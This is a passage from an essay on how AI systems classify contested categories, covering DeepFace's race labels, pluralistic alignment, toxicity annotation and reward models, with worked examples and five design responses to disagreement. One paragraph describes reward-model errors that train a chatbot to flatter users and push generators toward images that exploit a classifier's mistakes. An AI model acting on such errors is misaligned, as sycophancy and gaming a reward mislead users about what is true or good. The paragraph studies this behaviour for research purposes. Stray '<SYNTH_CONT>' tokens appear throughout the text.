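Two of the three groups prefer the long list to the short one, two prefer the short list to no list, and two prefer no list to the long one, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would have preferred another.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) add in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that principles are legitimate only if people have a recognized right to speak about and influence them. By this standard, even an excellent list of categories is defective if the people it classifies had no say in it.

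LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is mainly a question of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. He identifies three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, missing information, and conflict between the people a system affects. DeepFace's race model has all three. It was trained to reproduce the workers' labels, and its documentation gives no accuracy for race. The people who run it and the people in the photographs may also want different things, and perfect accuracy on FairFace's labels wouldn't resolve that conflict.

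LaCroix's emphasis on governance shouldn't excuse ordinary technical failures. In one audit, DeepFace labeled most Black women as men, and no consultation is needed to know that this is wrong.

### Pluralistic alignment needs groups too

Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to make AI systems reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and distinguish three goals. If someone asked whether Armenians are Middle Eastern, a chatbot designed for "Overton" pluralism would set out the range of views people hold. Under "steerable" pluralism, it would answer from a perspective the user specifies, such as the federal definition. Under "distributional" pluralism, it would say yes as often as a given population does. If that population were the Armenian respondents in the 2015 census test,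 the chatbot would usually say no.

Matching the distribution of people's answers makes sense for a simulated survey but not for a person who wants one answer. Someone must also decide whose answers to match, since Americans as a whole might answer differently from Armenians. So a method meant to respect disagreement can bring back the problem of choosing groups.

In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80 percent of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall average of 50 percent, although it is off by 60 points for each group. A survey that merged the two groups would hide the error. Dividing respondents into smaller groups would reveal it, but the estimates become less certain with fewer respondents in each group.

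They also warn against inferring people's opinions from a demographic label, which only identifies whom to ask. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) raises a related concern about a method that combines several "community" models, weighted by each community's share of the population. The method depends on each model representing its community well, which is hard to test. If the model for Latinos were trained mainly on data from Mexican Americans, giving it the correct weight wouldn't make it represent Cubans any better.

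An AI system can adapt to individuals instead of groups, which avoids guessing someone's views from their race. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model to one user's preferences using little information. But as Wu and Bodhwani note, satisfying individual users doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Adapting to individuals also can't settle cases where one person's preference affects someone else, such as when a user wants help insulting a neighbor.

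### How a "toxic" label becomes a chatbot's behavior

The closest parallel to a race label is probably a label for toxic language. Suppose a company pays three annotators to mark each comment in a dataset as toxic or not. In one comment, a gay man greets his friends with a slur that they use affectionately. Two annotators mark it toxic, and the third, who is gay, doesn't. If the company keeps only the majority label, the dataset lists the comment as toxic, with no record of the disagreement. A model trained on these labels can then go into a library, and other developers can use it to delete any comment that scores above some threshold.

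Chatbot developers often collect comparisons instead. Annotators choose the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to score replies in a way that predicts those choices. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, a standard formula for the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply is

P(first preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)].

Suppose a playwright wants help with a scene about the same group of friends. The first reply removes the slur and the second keeps it. Of 100 annotators, 80 are straight and 20 are gay. Ninety percent of the straight annotators prefer the first reply, but only 20 percent of the gay annotators do. The first reply gets 72 + 4 = 76 votes, so the difference between the two replies' scores should be ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15. A chatbot trained only to get the higher score would remove the slur every time, even though 24 of the 100 annotators preferred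 the reply that kept it. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a chatbot, which softens the effect.

A company can also write a rubric, a set of instructions that another language model uses to grade replies. One instruction might be "Penalize slurs that demean a group." Like the category list in a vision-language prompt, a rubric is easy to correct. Someone could add an exception for people who use a slur about themselves, without hiring new annotators. But "demean" is the kind of placeholder Gabriel warns about, and what the rule means in practice will depend on how the grading model applies the word.

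*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's validity tests to language models used as judges. For this rubric, a developer could check whether the grader gives the same reply similar scores on different days, and whether its scores match the reactions of people the slur targets.

Labels for toxicity and harm differ from race labels in several ways. People can state their own race, and for many purposes their answer should settle the matter. Nobody has the same authority over whether a comment is toxic, since the speaker, the target and a bystander may all disagree. But almost everyone would call a death threat harmful, so a company can fix the rules for clear cases and allow more flexibility in disputed ones.

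Training also pushes a chatbot toward whatever its reward model scores highly, including replies that score well by mistake. A race classifier such as FairFace is under less pressure, because people don't change their faces to get a better result. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites formal work by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia on one such reward model mistake. If annotators favor replies that agree with the user, training on their preferences makes the chatbot more likely to flatter. Using a race classifier as part of an image generator's reward similarly pushes the generator toward images that score well because of the classifier's mistakes.

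A company can remove race categories from a face library, but it can't build a chatbot that avoids judgements about harm. If a user asks for help with a text that contains a slur, the chatbot has to keep the slur, delete it or decline to help, and none of these options is neutral.

### Five ways to design for disagreement

Developers have several options besides one permanent list. The table shows what each could look like in practice.

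| Response | Face library | Toxicity scorer |
|---|---|---|
| State a purpose | Different lists for testing cameras and studying landlords | Different rules for a children's game and a historical archive |
| Offer several taxonomies | Results for four, six and seven race groups | Separate scores based on different groups' judgements |
| Involve affected people | Pacific Islanders help decide whether to add a category | People whom a slur targets help write the rule |
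| Revise on a schedule | A new list every five years, with the old one still available | A yearly review of disputed words |
| Refuse to classify | No race output | No automatic score, so a moderator decides |

Haslanger's approach supports categories tied to a purpose, and Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which understanding of a concept they are measuring. This takes little more than careful writing. However, studies with different purposes become harder to compare, and a developer can't enforce the stated purpose once someone has downloaded the model, so a landlord, for example, can ignore the words "for audits only".

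Abdu and colleagues support using several taxonomies side by side because they think different schemes may suit different settings, and TimmaJ's software already returns two. Another reason to use several comes from Gallie, who argues that recognizing rival uses of a concept can improve one's own. But this approach requires extra labeling and produces more false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 unrelated comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a gap that isn't there, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. She can limit this risk, and the temptation to pick a flattering result, by naming her main taxonomy before she sees the data.

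Gabriel and Ghazavi, LaCroix, and Hanna and colleagues all want affected people to have more influence. Involving them takes time, and they often disagree with each other. Those who speak up may also hold different views from the people they speak for. Many of OMB's commenters, for example, disagreed with most Armenian respondents about which category Armenians belong in. A developer who consults only organizations could get a misleading answer, so the process should include a survey of the people affected.

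Scheduled revision follows from Hacking's account of classifications as moving targets, though he doesn't propose a timetable. LaCroix comes closer, since he wants institutions to keep managing misalignment instead of trying to solve it once. Every revision interrupts comparisons over time, but researchers can reduce this problem by classifying one sample under both the old and new categories. If 50 of 700 people move from White to Middle Eastern, researchers can adjust the older totals by the same proportion, at least until the population changes.

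Refusal has both moderate and radical supporters. Jacobs and Wallach would rule out a measurement only where using it compromises important values. The writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman, whom Hanna and colleagues cite, goes further and argues that people who debate how an algorithm forms its groups miss the larger question of whether anyone should be locked up. Microsoft's withdrawal of gender labels shows that a company can stop assigning a category without closing the whole service. But auditors then lose a way to find unequal treatment, which is the blindness that Benthall and Haynes describe.

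A developer can combine these responses. Serengil could offer a choice of race models and also leave race out of DeepFace's default output. Users who rely on the default to get a race label would then have to change a line or two of code. This wouldn't stop a determined landlord, but people who only wanted an age estimate would no longer get a race label too.
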